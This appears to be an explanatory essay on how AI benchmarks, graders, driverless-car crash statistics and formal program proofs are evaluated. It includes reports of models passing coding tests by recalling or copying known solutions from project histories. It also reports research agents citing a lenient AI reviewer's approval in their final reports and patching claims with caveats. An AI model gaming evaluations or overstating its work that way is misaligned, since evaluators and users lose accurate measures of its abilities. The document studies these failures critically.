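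A model that solved every task except the 82 faulty ones would score 83.6%. To score well above that, it would have to pass tests that a correct solution could be expected to fail, which models can do if they have seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter named `edit_only` that the description did not clearly call for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

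OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. The benchmark's public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimating that about 30% of those tasks were broken.

That estimate came from two reviews that reached different totals. An automated filter first examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. In one review, AI agents investigated each flagged task several times, running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks to be broken. In the other, five engineers examined each flagged task and formed their own view before looking at the automated analysis. They judged 249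 to be broken. The 49-task difference depends on how strictly people judge, for example whether they think a programmer could reasonably have inferred a missing requirement. Neither total includes any broken tasks among the 445 that the filter did not flag.

The best models were already passing 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, solving every sound task would give a score of only 70%, so these models must also have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some broken tasks have lax tests that an incomplete fix can pass. Models may have passed others by copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded histories.

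OpenAI's own models compete on these benchmarks, so it is not a neutral auditor. But it published worked examples from SWE-bench Verified that anyone can check. Epoch AI, an outside group, has also become more critical of the benchmark. It once described the error rate as relatively low, and it now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

### Errors in mathematics benchmarks

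Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark originally had 350 problems written and vetted by expert mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number or a formula, and gets one point if the answer is correct and none otherwise.

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed that most of these flags were valid, but had people review the problems before changing any scores. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the new version released in June corrected 135 problems and removed 12, a total of 147, which was more than the AI review had flagged. The errors affected 19 of the 50 problems in the hardest tier and 128 of the other 300.

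Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that every model scored higher on the corrected version but the rankings stayed similar. This makes sense if the errors had lowered all the strong models' scores by about the same amount. A benchmark with many wrong answers in its key may therefore still show which of two models is better at mathematics, but it is much less useful for measuring how often either is right.

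Selecting questions for difficulty also selects for errors, so a benchmark can have many wrong answers in its key even when experts wrote it. Suppose mathematicians write 100 questions and give five of them the wrong answer. A model that solves 80% of the 95 sound questions fails the other 19, and it is also marked wrong on the five with wrong answers. If an organiser keeps only the questions marked wrong, 24 remain, and about 21% of them have a wrong key, compared with 5% originally.

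Some organisers select questions this way, though less severely. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes how 49 mathematicians wrote 100 research-level questions, most of them at a three-day workshop. Their platform accepted a question only if at most three of five AI models answered it correctly. Contributors then had to write out a full solution, and in several cases they discovered that their own answer was wrong. Neither the models nor the other contributors saw these solutions.

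A later review by language models flagged 16 possible problems. The questions' authors examined them, which led to 12 revisions, mostly minor, and three removals. Further testing led the authors to correct four more answers, three of them to the answer GPT-5.5 Pro had given. In the fourth case, both the original key and the model's answer were wrong, which suggests that the authors worked the problem out again rather than deferring to the model.

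Models were useful here because their disagreement with the answer key gave the authors a reason to check it again. But if the model and the key contain the same mistake, the model's answer is marked correct and nobody has a reason to investigate. MYCIN's evaluators likewise could not detect errors that they shared with the program.

### Wrong keys and ambiguous questions

The question "How many natural numbers are less than 10?" is ambiguous. Some mathematicians count 0 as a natural number and would answer 10, while others start at 1 and would answer 9. An answer key that lists 11 is wrong under either convention. If the key lists 9, it is correct under one convention, but someone who answers 10 loses a point for an answer that is correct under the other.

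These faults need different repairs. A careful solver can show that 11 is wrong without asking the author. But mathematics can't settle whether the author meant to include 0, so the author must either rewrite the question or accept both answers.

A question can also be clear but not the one its author intended. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a mistake in the wording of a public FrontierMath problem. Several models had answered 281718171540, which was correct for the problem as written, but Epoch AI had meant to set a different problem. Scoring programs can contain errors too. In January 2026 Epoch AI found one in the scoring of a problem from the hardest tier, regraded the old answers and credited five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. The private part of that tier had 48 problems, so each was worth about two percentage points.

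Coding tasks are harder to classify, because programmers expect to work out some requirements from the existing code. One SWE-bench Verified task comes from SymPy, a mathematics program. According to the task description, a function for solving equations of the form xⁿ = a mod p misses the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. SymPy's developers fixed this and two other issues in a single change, and the tests cover all three, so a model that fixes only the described issue will fail.

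When a test checks for something the task description leaves out, we could blame either the test or the description. OpenAI called this type of fault a "wide" test in February 2026 and renamed the category "underspecified prompts" in July. Choosing which to change requires deciding what the task should have been. For SWE-bench Pro, the investigating agents read nearby code to see whether it would have resolved an apparent ambiguity, but somebody still had to decide how much a programmer could be expected to infer.

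### Language models as graders

Many answers can be written in too many ways for a simple comparison with a key. For example, n(n + 1)/2 and (n² + n)/2 are the same formula. Stump and colleagues used GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to decide whether each model's answer matched the author's. This task is fairly limited because the grader is given the right answer. To grade a proof or an essay without a key, the grader must apply its own standard or one that somebody has written for it.

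*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) contains several sets of instructions for models that grade proofs. One tells the model to read from the beginning and stop at the first mistake or "unjustified leap". Another tells it to act as a coordinator at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, and reject any proof that applies a theorem without checking that its conditions hold. Researchers writing for specialists often leave such routine checks to the reader. A grader that followed the second set of instructions perfectly could therefore reject a proof that a journal would accept, so whoever writes the instructions still sets the standard.

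Researchers usually validate a grader by having people mark some of the same work and comparing the results, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1 and physicians. The sample needs enough good work as well as bad. Otherwise a grader that rejects everything will look accurate, as the program that always answered "no bankruptcy" did.

OpenAI's recent audit of SWE-bench Pro compared agents and engineers on a different kind of judgement, whether a task is fair. When the agent review assigned a fault to a category, the engineers' judgements overlapped with it in 74% of cases, though this figure may have been raised by letting the engineers consult the automated analysis after forming their first opinion. They disagreed most about tests that were too lax, which the engineers identified in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%. It is troubling that the agents identified fewer, because a lax test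 makes a model look more capable than it is.

### Research questions without a key

Research often has no answer key, because part of the work is deciding what would count as a good answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them, and the other was about how to detect when the data in a table has shifted from what a model expects. Claude worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 in model usage credit plus computing power for experiments. One of each paper's authors then graded the result as a conference reviewer would.

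Both reviewers rejected the AI-written papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas scored 2 and the paper on tables scored 1. The agents had done the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, but the reviewers objected to their reasoning. In the paper on tables, the agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could help. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "'proof by example' fallacy". The other reviewer, David Africa, complained that the agent seemed to have picked its main personality traits by hand and that one of its measures might be circular.

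The agents also had AI reviewers, which found many of the same faults. A reviewing agent that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. But it mostly returned "Weak Reject" for papers that the human reviewers considered clear rejections, and it listed the most damaging faults among many minor ones. A separate tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents cited its verdict in their final reports. After negative reviews, the agents usually narrowed their claims or added caveats instead of redesigning the research.

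Kirgis and colleagues caution that they cannot tell how accurate the AI reviewers were. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. To measure accuracy, they would need to give the same reviewers good papers too.

The human verdicts also have weaknesses. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and each had already spent months answering the question in their own way. They were also co-authors of the study, and some of its leading researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. Two papers are a very small sample, though another run on the question about tables, with GPT-5.6 Sol, showed similar failings.

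Ordinary conference review would not obviously be more reliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two separate NeurIPS committees reviewed the same submissions and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. The two rejections are still fairly convincing, because scores of 1 and 2 out of 6 are far from the borderline and the reviewers gave specific reasons that other experts can examine. However, they cannot show how often such agents would fail on other questions.

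A stronger study might mix AI-written papers with human ones and hide who wrote each, as the third MYCIN evaluation did with prescriptions. But the original authors would recognise their own paper, so the study would have to exclude the reviewers who know the most about the question.

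## Driverless cars: evidence from miles driven

No document lists the right manoeuvre for every situation on the road, but researchers can count driverless cars' crashes in service and compare the rate with that of human drivers. By the end of June 2026, cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's ride-hailing company, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Their record is strong evidence that they injure fewer people than human drivers do, but it does not yet show whether they kill fewer. Every such comparison also depends on someone's decision about which crashes and drivers to count.

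### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a car has the same small probability p of failing in every mile, and that what happens in one mile does not affect the next. The probability that it drives n miles without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−pn). A clean record is convincing only if a car with an unacceptable failure rate would have been unlikely to achieve it. If we set that chance at 5%, the number of miles follows:

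1. e^(−pn) = 0.05.
2. Taking logarithms, pn = ln 20, or about 3.
3. Therefore n is about 3/p.

Statisticians would then claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that this means a car with a higher failure rate would have had at most a 5% chance of a clean record. The probability that the car is safe also depends on how likely it was to be safe before anyone tested it, so it need not be 95%.

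Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied the bound to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time, Google's driverless car project, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles.

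The bound assumes that no one dies. If one person dies, the same claim requires about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, during which about 96 people would be expected to die. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), an earlier version of the paper by Zhao and colleagues, cites RAND's figure of 4.97 billion miles to demonstrate that a fleet is safer than human drivers if it is 20% safer. About 43 people would be expected to die over that distance.

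### Testing for ultra-high reliability

Engineers often want an aircraft system to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. The bound then requires about three billion hours without a failure, or 342,000 years of operation. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need 342 years. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli, and separately Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, argued that testing cannot establish such reliability. Zhao and colleagues, who include Strigini, summarise the argument that some systems must be so reliable that gaining sufficient confidence in them from testing alone would take an infeasible amount of failure-free testing.

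A long record without a failure is also weaker evidence of future reliability than one might expect. If we start by treating all failure rates as equally likely, a system that has run for n hours without failing has a probability of n/(n + m) of running for another m hours without failing. After ten years without a failure, it has a 50% chance of going another ten.

Using two redundant programs makes a very low failure rate easier to demonstrate only if their failures are independent. Two programs that each fail once in about 32,000 hours would then fail together only once in a billion hours, and testing each of them is feasible. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places, and to show that the failures are independent, testers would have to look for joint failures, which are as rare as the event they want to rule out.

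Zhao and colleagues reply that engineers already have some evidence about the car's safety. Engineers may have verified a simple subsystem that brings the car to a safe stop, or know how similar designs turned out. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, an assessor states only a limited prior belief, for example 90% confidence that the car meets the engineers' target of being at least 100 times safer than a human driver. The method then uses whichever probability distribution consistent with this belief gives the most pessimistic result. If nobody has died, that distribution puts 90% of the probability exactly at the target and the other 10% just above the human death rate.

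The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 and needs 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. The clean miles must therefore multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1, which takes about 69 million miles. The 2019 paper gives the same comparison of 69 million miles with 275 million.

Most of the confidence in this example comes from the prior belief, since the driving only raises it from 90% to 95%. An assessor who began at 50% would need about 273 million miles, and one who began at 10% would need 476 million. The method protects against careless mathematics, but someone still has to justify the 90%. That may be possible for a simple emergency-stop system, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that engineers cannot yet prove the design of the machine-learned parts correct. The method also doesn't help much once people have died. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*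 finds that with 43 deaths, the required mileage is prohibitive under every method it compares.

In simulation, testers can stage one dangerous situation after another instead of waiting for rare events. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a test track for *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026). The system showed 6 of 14 required competencies and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The tests also found previously unknown dangerous scenarios. Such tests are a good way to reject an unsafe car, but passing them is weaker evidence that a car is safe, because a simulator contains only what its designers put into it, and designers can overlook things, as those of the Thule radar overlooked the moon.

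The remaining reply is to build a large enough fleet. Waymo's cars drove 50.7 million miles between April and June 2026, and at that pace they would cover RAND's 275 million miles in about 16 months. The 1993 argument is therefore much weaker against the claim that a car matches the human death rate, but it still holds for more ambitious targets. Showing that a car has a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers would take 27.5 billion miles, or about 136 years at Waymo's current pace. A fleet also gathers this evidence by driving among the public, whereas Kalra and Paddock asked what anyone could show before the cars went on sale.

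### Waymo's record

The table compares crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars through June 2026 with the number expected if human drivers had driven the same distance in the same areas. It covers surface streets in five metropolitan areas (Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta) and counts crashes regardless of fault.

| Outcome | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
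|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% | 63–92% |

The counts in the first three rows are calculated from the rates and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals are calculated from those counts, assuming that crashes are independent and the human rates are exactly known. The intervals therefore account for chance variation in the number of crashes, but not for error from a badly chosen human rate.

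Waymo did this analysis itself. It takes its crashes from reports it must file with the federal road-safety agency, publishes the data for others to check, and uses methods from its own peer-reviewed papers. The best independent check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by insurers. It compares Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles, through 2024, with 222 billion human miles in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes serious enough to report to the police per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. That is 68% fewer crashes per mile (ratio 0.32, 95% interval 0.25 to 0.40).

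The check is not fully independent, because Waymo supplied the mileage, and Teoh and Kidd had earlier written a checklist for such studies with Waymo researchers. But the IIHS researchers classified the crashes themselves and made no assumptions about how many crashes human drivers don't report. They could not assess other companies, because none publishes enough mileage data.

Waymo's advantage varies greatly by type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against 404 expected for human drivers, but 88 front-to-rear crashes against 169. Front-to-rear crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes and only a sixth of the human total, even though Waymo has fewer of them per mile. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) explains that when one type of crash falls by more than the total, its share falls and other types take up a larger share. Teoh and colleagues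 found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often, though the uncertainty interval for that estimate just includes no difference.

### Whether the miles suffice for a claim about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths and says it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant one. Its 271.3 million miles are close to RAND's 275 million, but RAND's figure applies only if nobody has died, and it is based on the national death rate for all roads.

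RAND's rate is also the number of deaths per mile driven by everyone, while a fleet operator counts every fatal crash that involves one of its cars. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other. There was one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver had one crash in 100 miles. A fleet's rate should therefore be compared with the number of human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes per mile. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 such vehicles in 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles.

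At that rate, a fleet driving 271.3 million miles would be in about six fatal crashes. If Waymo's cars had been in none or one, we could claim with 95% confidence that they are in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, but two would be slightly too many. The estimate is rough because it leaves out Atlanta and does not adjust for where Waymo drives. Even so, the conclusion could depend on a single crash, perhaps one in which a speeding driver hit a stationary Waymo car.

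Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's first 50 million miles. This is weak evidence, because a fleet with the human rate would average about 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance and would have none about a third of the time. The three crashes in the table's first row are more informative. That row includes any deaths Waymo has classified, but excludes crashes for which it couldn't obtain a police report. A car that avoids serious injuries probably avoids many deaths too, but a few unusual failures could kill people without causing many injuries.

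### What counts as a crash

Federal rules long required operators of driverless cars to report any physical contact that might have caused damage. Human drivers report far less, and more than half of American crashes in 2019 were never reported to the police. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) notes that federal records list 797 Waymo crashes in six months. According to Waymo, 41% of its reported collisions changed the speed of either vehicle by less than one mile per hour.

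Teoh and colleagues read the account of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed the cases where no two did. Of 372 incidents involving driverless Waymo cars, they judged 25 reportable, 39 possibly reportable and 308 not reportable.

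The published result counts the first two groups and puts Waymo's crash rate 68% below the human rate. Counting only the 25 clear cases puts it 88% below, and counting all 372 puts it 83% above. The last comparison would be unfair, because it compares every scrape by a Waymo car with only the human crashes that reached the police. Still, whether Waymo's rate is above or below the human rate depends on a judgement about what a reasonable person would do.

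Still, the finding would be reversed only if the researchers had wrongly rejected many incidents. Human drivers would have had about 203 reported crashes over the same distance, so Waymo would match them only if 139 of the 308 rejected incidents, or 45%, were really reportable. Across all companies, the police were involved in only 16% of rejected incidents. Injury crashes and airbag deployments require less judgement to identify, and Waymo does well on those too.

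### Which human drivers to compare with

The human crash rate chosen for comparison affects the result more than most of the uncertainty in Waymo's own numbers. In San Francisco, Waymo compares its cars with a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. For roughly the same region, Teoh and colleagues use 1.27, less than a fifth of that. They average over the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars mostly drive. Waymo also raises the human rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes not reported to the police.

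Both adjustments are sensible, since a fair comparison needs similar streets and similar reporting, but they affect the result. Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The human rate also changes between editions of Waymo's data. It was 3.91 injury crashes per million miles in the edition to March 2026 and 3.77 in the next. Waymo announced that at least 841 people had avoided injury, but this estimate depends on the human rate Waymo chose and would have been about 878 at the March rate.

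The average driver is also a low standard. Human crash rates include crashes by impaired, distracted or aggressive drivers, as Teoh and colleagues point out, so a lower rate does not make a car "safe". Comparing the cars with sober, attentive drivers would be more demanding, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover, so their crash rate can't be calculated. Infobae also reports that critics object to comparing Waymo's new, sensor-laden cars with old ones, because they think the results mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking.

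Insurance data largely rule out the objection that Waymo's cars are safer only because they are newer. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re covering 25.3 million miles. The study found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims for Waymo's cars than for human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than for human drivers in the newest cars. If newer equipment explained most of Waymo's advantage, the second figure would be much lower.

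Empty cars also bias the comparison. Of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 31 involved a car with nobody inside to injure, which lowers the injury rate even if the driving is no better. But empty cars cannot explain the whole difference, because the injury rate still includes pedestrians and people in other vehicles, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board.

### New software and new roads

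The zero-failure bound assumes a constant failure rate, but Waymo keeps changing its software. It combines the miles from all its releases, on the grounds that dividing them would leave too few for firm conclusions. The combined miles are a reasonable basis for judging the effect of the service so far, but they cannot show that the newest release is as safe as the old ones. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that each software version needs some road testing of its own, because changes do not always improve reliability. Zhao and colleagues also warn against basing safety claims on the trend in how often human drivers have to take over.

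A software update matters more for claims about deaths than for claims about injuries. The difference between Waymo's March and June totals implies about 27 injury crashes in the latest 50.7 million miles, when human drivers would have had around 190. Three months of driving is therefore enough to show whether a new release has made injuries much more common. But three months without a fatal crash would only show that the fatal crash rate is below about 6 per 100 million miles, a limit more than double the human rate. If Waymo stopped counting its old miles after every major update, it might never drive enough to make a claim about deaths.

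Zhao and colleagues suggest reusing some of the evidence from before a change. The assessor states how confident they are about the relationship between the failure rates before and after the change, and the method again assumes the worst case consistent with that belief. This uses the old miles without assuming that nothing has changed, but the assessor must have grounds for the belief. The bound also assumes that failures are independent, whereas a fault in a new release could affect thousands of cars at once.

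New places raise a similar problem. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) caution that Waymo's cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads. Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, and its current cities get little snow. Early results from a new city can mislead in either direction. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% above that of human drivers, but they based this on two crashes in about 555,000 miles. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles there and reported 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The additional miles resolved the doubt about Austin, but they provide little evidence of how safely the cars would drive in a city with icy roads.

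Before deploying a release, Waymo decides whether it is safe enough using a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use. It uses its crash record only afterwards, to check that process.

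## The seL4 kernel and the dispute over what a program proof shows

A proof can cover every possible input to a program without running it, whereas tests cover only the inputs tried. In 2009 a team in Sydney completed such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. Critics had argued since 1979 that program proofs would either never succeed or show much less than they appear to. seL4 is a good test of their arguments because its developers publish what they proved, what they had to assume and where faults have since turned up.

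### How a program proof works

The program below divides a by b using only subtraction. It leaves the quotient in q and the remainder in r.

```
q = 0
r = a
while r >= b:
    r = r - b
    q = q + 1
```

The precondition, or condition on the input, is that a and b are whole numbers, with a ≥ 0 and b > 0. The postcondition, or condition on the output, is that a = q × b + r and 0 ≤ r < b. For example, if a is 17 and b is 5, r goes from 17 to 12, then 7, then 2, and q ends at 3.

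The proof covers all inputs at once by using an invariant, a statement that holds every time the program reaches the top of the loop. Here the invariant is a = q × b + r and r ≥ 0.

1. At the start, q = 0 and r = a, so q × b + r = a. The precondition guarantees that r ≥ 0.
2. Each pass replaces r with r − b and q with q + 1. Since (q + 1) × b + (r − b) = q × b + r, the total is still a. The loop body runs only if r ≥ b, so the new r is not negative.
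3. The loop stops when r < b. Together with the invariant, this gives the postcondition.
4. Each pass lowers r by at least 1, and r never falls below 0, so the loop must stop.

If b were 0, r would never shrink and the program would run forever. The precondition excludes this case, so whoever uses the program has to make sure b is never 0.

The proof also assumes that numbers can be any size, while a computer stores them in a fixed number of bits. This causes no error here, because neither q nor r ever exceeds a. It could cause one in a program that averages two numbers by adding them and halving the sum, on a machine whose numbers run from 0 to 255 and then start again at 0. Given 200 and 100, the program would store their sum as 44 and return 22 instead of 150. A proof that ignored the size limit would still be valid, but only for a machine that can store numbers of any size, and no such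 machine exists.

### From specification to machine code

An operating system's kernel is the part with unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every other program on the computer. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel kept small by moving other functions, such as device drivers, into ordinary programs. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, describe a proof about the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code. They assumed that its 600 lines of assembler, code that closely follows the processor's instructions, were correct.

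The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification defines what each request to the kernel does, but not how. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms. A tool generated this specification from a prototype that the developers could run on simulated hardware. The third description is the C code, which the developers wrote by hand from the prototype to make the kernel fast.

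The team proved that each description refines the one above it, meaning that the more detailed version does only what the less detailed one allows. Suppose an abstract specification requires a kernel to pick a program that is ready to run. The executable specification might search a list in order of priority, and the C code might do the same search by following a chain of memory addresses. A refinement proof would show that the C code always picks a program that is ready, but not that every program gets a turn, because a kernel that always picked the same ready program would also meet this specification.

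Isabelle/HOL, the team's proof assistant, checks every step, but people have to construct and guide the proof. Around 80% of the properties they proved concerned invariants. For example, a kernel may keep a list in which every item points to the next item and back to the previous one. The proof must show that no kernel function breaks these links, including functions unrelated to the list. *seL4 verification*, a secondary summary, puts the effort at about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or some 23 lines for each line of C.

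The designers also made the kernel easier to prove correct. They ran it on a single processor with interrupts mostly disabled, so that other activity could rarely break into an operation. They also let programs outside the kernel decide how to share out memory. The proof therefore shows that the kernel's mechanism for allocating memory works, but not that those programs use it sensibly.

In 2009 the proof covered one ARM-based platform and stopped at the C code, so users had to trust the compiler, the program that translates C into machine code. On some platforms, automatic tools now prove that the machine code matches the C. Other proofs show that the kernel stops one program from altering or obtaining another's data, or interfering with its resources, without permission. For some configurations, a further proof covers the software that sets up these permissions when the computer starts.

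Not every version of seL4 has all of these proofs. The multiprocessor version had no functional proof when the project described its record. *Which code is verified?*, a discussion on the project's forum, explains that build options determine which source files the kernel contains, and that the proof does not cover some of those files. The claim that seL4 is verified is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the configuration.

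seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what users still have to trust:

| Part of the system | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|
| Assembler | About 340 lines on ARM, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel, are correct |
| Hardware | The chip behaves as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it |
| Cache and address translation | The assembler manages them correctly, and they do not change what the kernel does |
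| Boot code | About 1,200 lines load the kernel and put it into a correct starting state |
| Virtual memory | The team identified every condition that keeps the kernel's own use of memory normal |
| Devices that write directly to memory | They are absent or never overwrite the kernel |
| Secrecy (for that proof only) | The model includes every channel through which information could leak |

The assumption about virtual memory depends on human judgement. Isabelle/HOL checked that the kernel meets the conditions on the team's list but could not check that the list was complete, and the project asks users to trust the team on this.

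The project reports that nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use. Over the same period, developers found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel, including the boot code. This comparison is informative because the same project produced both kinds of code. But the count is the project's own, and a functional-correctness defect is a departure from the specification, so mistakes in the specification itself would not be counted.

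*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, which the project quotes, provides outside evidence. The researchers used about six years of processor time to test CompCert, a compiler with its own correctness proof. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler they had tested in which their tool could not find wrong machine code.

### Whether a proof needs readers

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by explaining the proof to colleagues, sending it to referees, restating it in their own terms and using the theorem in other work, rather than by checking a chain of formal steps. These activities expose mistakes. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ, and it took eleven years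 for another mathematician to find the flaw.

They argued that a program proof can't go through this process because it is so long, tedious and shallow that nobody will read it, so people must either believe it blindly or not at all. They also predicted that nobody would ever verify a system large and flexible enough for real work, and that an automatic verifier, if someone built one, would never report "VERIFIED".

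seL4 is a counterexample to this prediction. So is CompCert, although neither is as large as the business systems they also had in mind. In 1985 Smith put the state of the art at programs of several hundred lines, while the proposed American missile defence system would need at least ten million. At 8,700 lines, seL4 is well beyond the first figure but less than a thousandth of the second.

The journal printed a range of responses in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). In one, Maurer compared a verifier with a compiler. Nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces, yet programmers trust it. He also disputed the claim that nobody would rush to tell a colleague about a verification, saying he had done so himself.

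Maurer's colleague could not prove that a certain sorting program always stops. The program compares neighbouring items in a list of 100 numbers. It moves forward one place if the pair is in order. Otherwise it swaps the two numbers and moves back one place. Its position, I, goes both up and down, so it isn't obvious that the program stops. About a mile into a drive on the motorway, Maurer thought of counting the out-of-order pairs in the whole list, neighbouring or not. Each swap lowers this count, U, by 1.

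After a little experimentation, Maurer found the quantity 2U − I + 99. A step forward lowers it by 1. A swap lowers 2U by 2 and stepping back adds 1, so the quantity falls by 1. At the first position the program cannot step back, so it moves forward after a swap and the quantity falls by 3. The quantity is a whole number that falls on every pass and is never negative at the top of the loop, so the program must stop. Maurer drove back to tell his colleague.

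The story shows that a program proof can contain an idea worth explaining, but De Millo and colleagues had already granted this for short algorithms. They denied that large production systems are made up of such algorithms. In their view, more than half of the code in these systems handles user interfaces and error messages, and a mathematician would find little to enjoy in it.

Their account of mathematics is also incomplete, because the social process in mathematics sometimes fails. In their own example, an American and a Japanese group of topologists announced contradictory results. Neither group could find the mistake in the other's calculations, and the Japanese group went back to reconsider only after a third group's proof agreed with the American result. A formal version of the mistaken proof would have failed at a particular step.

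*Social processes, program verification and all that* (Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan, 2009) gives a later example, Thomas Hales's proof about the densest way to pack equal spheres. Much of the proof depended on computer calculations. Three years after Hales submitted it, the reviewers believed it was correct but could not check it thoroughly. Hales then began a project to check it with proof assistants. By 2009 researchers had also formalized a proof of the four-colour theorem, the result Kempe thought he had proved.

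Asperti and colleagues accept that people develop proofs and programs together, and argue that formal checking can support that work. They also answer the objection that formal proofs would be impossibly long by pointing out that a formal proof, like an ordinary one, can use earlier theorems without repeating their proofs. De Millo and colleagues had cited an estimate of 2,000 pages for one theorem, even if the proof could start from set theory and elementary analysis.

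Changing the software is a more serious difficulty. De Millo and colleagues saw no reason to think that a proof would carry over to a program with one altered line. Maurer replied that unaltered subroutines keep their proofs, so a program with n subroutines needs only n + 1 proofs. seL4 partly supports both sides. Its proof is divided function by function, as Maurer recommended, but an invariant about shared data must hold throughout the kernel, so a change to one function can require new proof work on unchanged functions.

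De Millo and colleagues also feared that programmers who trusted a proof would remove their other safeguards, making any failure a disaster. The seL4 project still runs hundreds of tests after every change to the code, partly to check whether the specification matches what the developers intended.

The objection that holds up best after seL4 is about the specification. People's requirements start out informal and a program is formal, so somebody has to translate one into the other, and no formal proof can cover that step. Maurer agreed that a proof can show only that a program meets its specification. He expected a verified program to go wrong by following its specification to the letter, for example by sending a cheque for $0.00 because the specification didn't forbid it.

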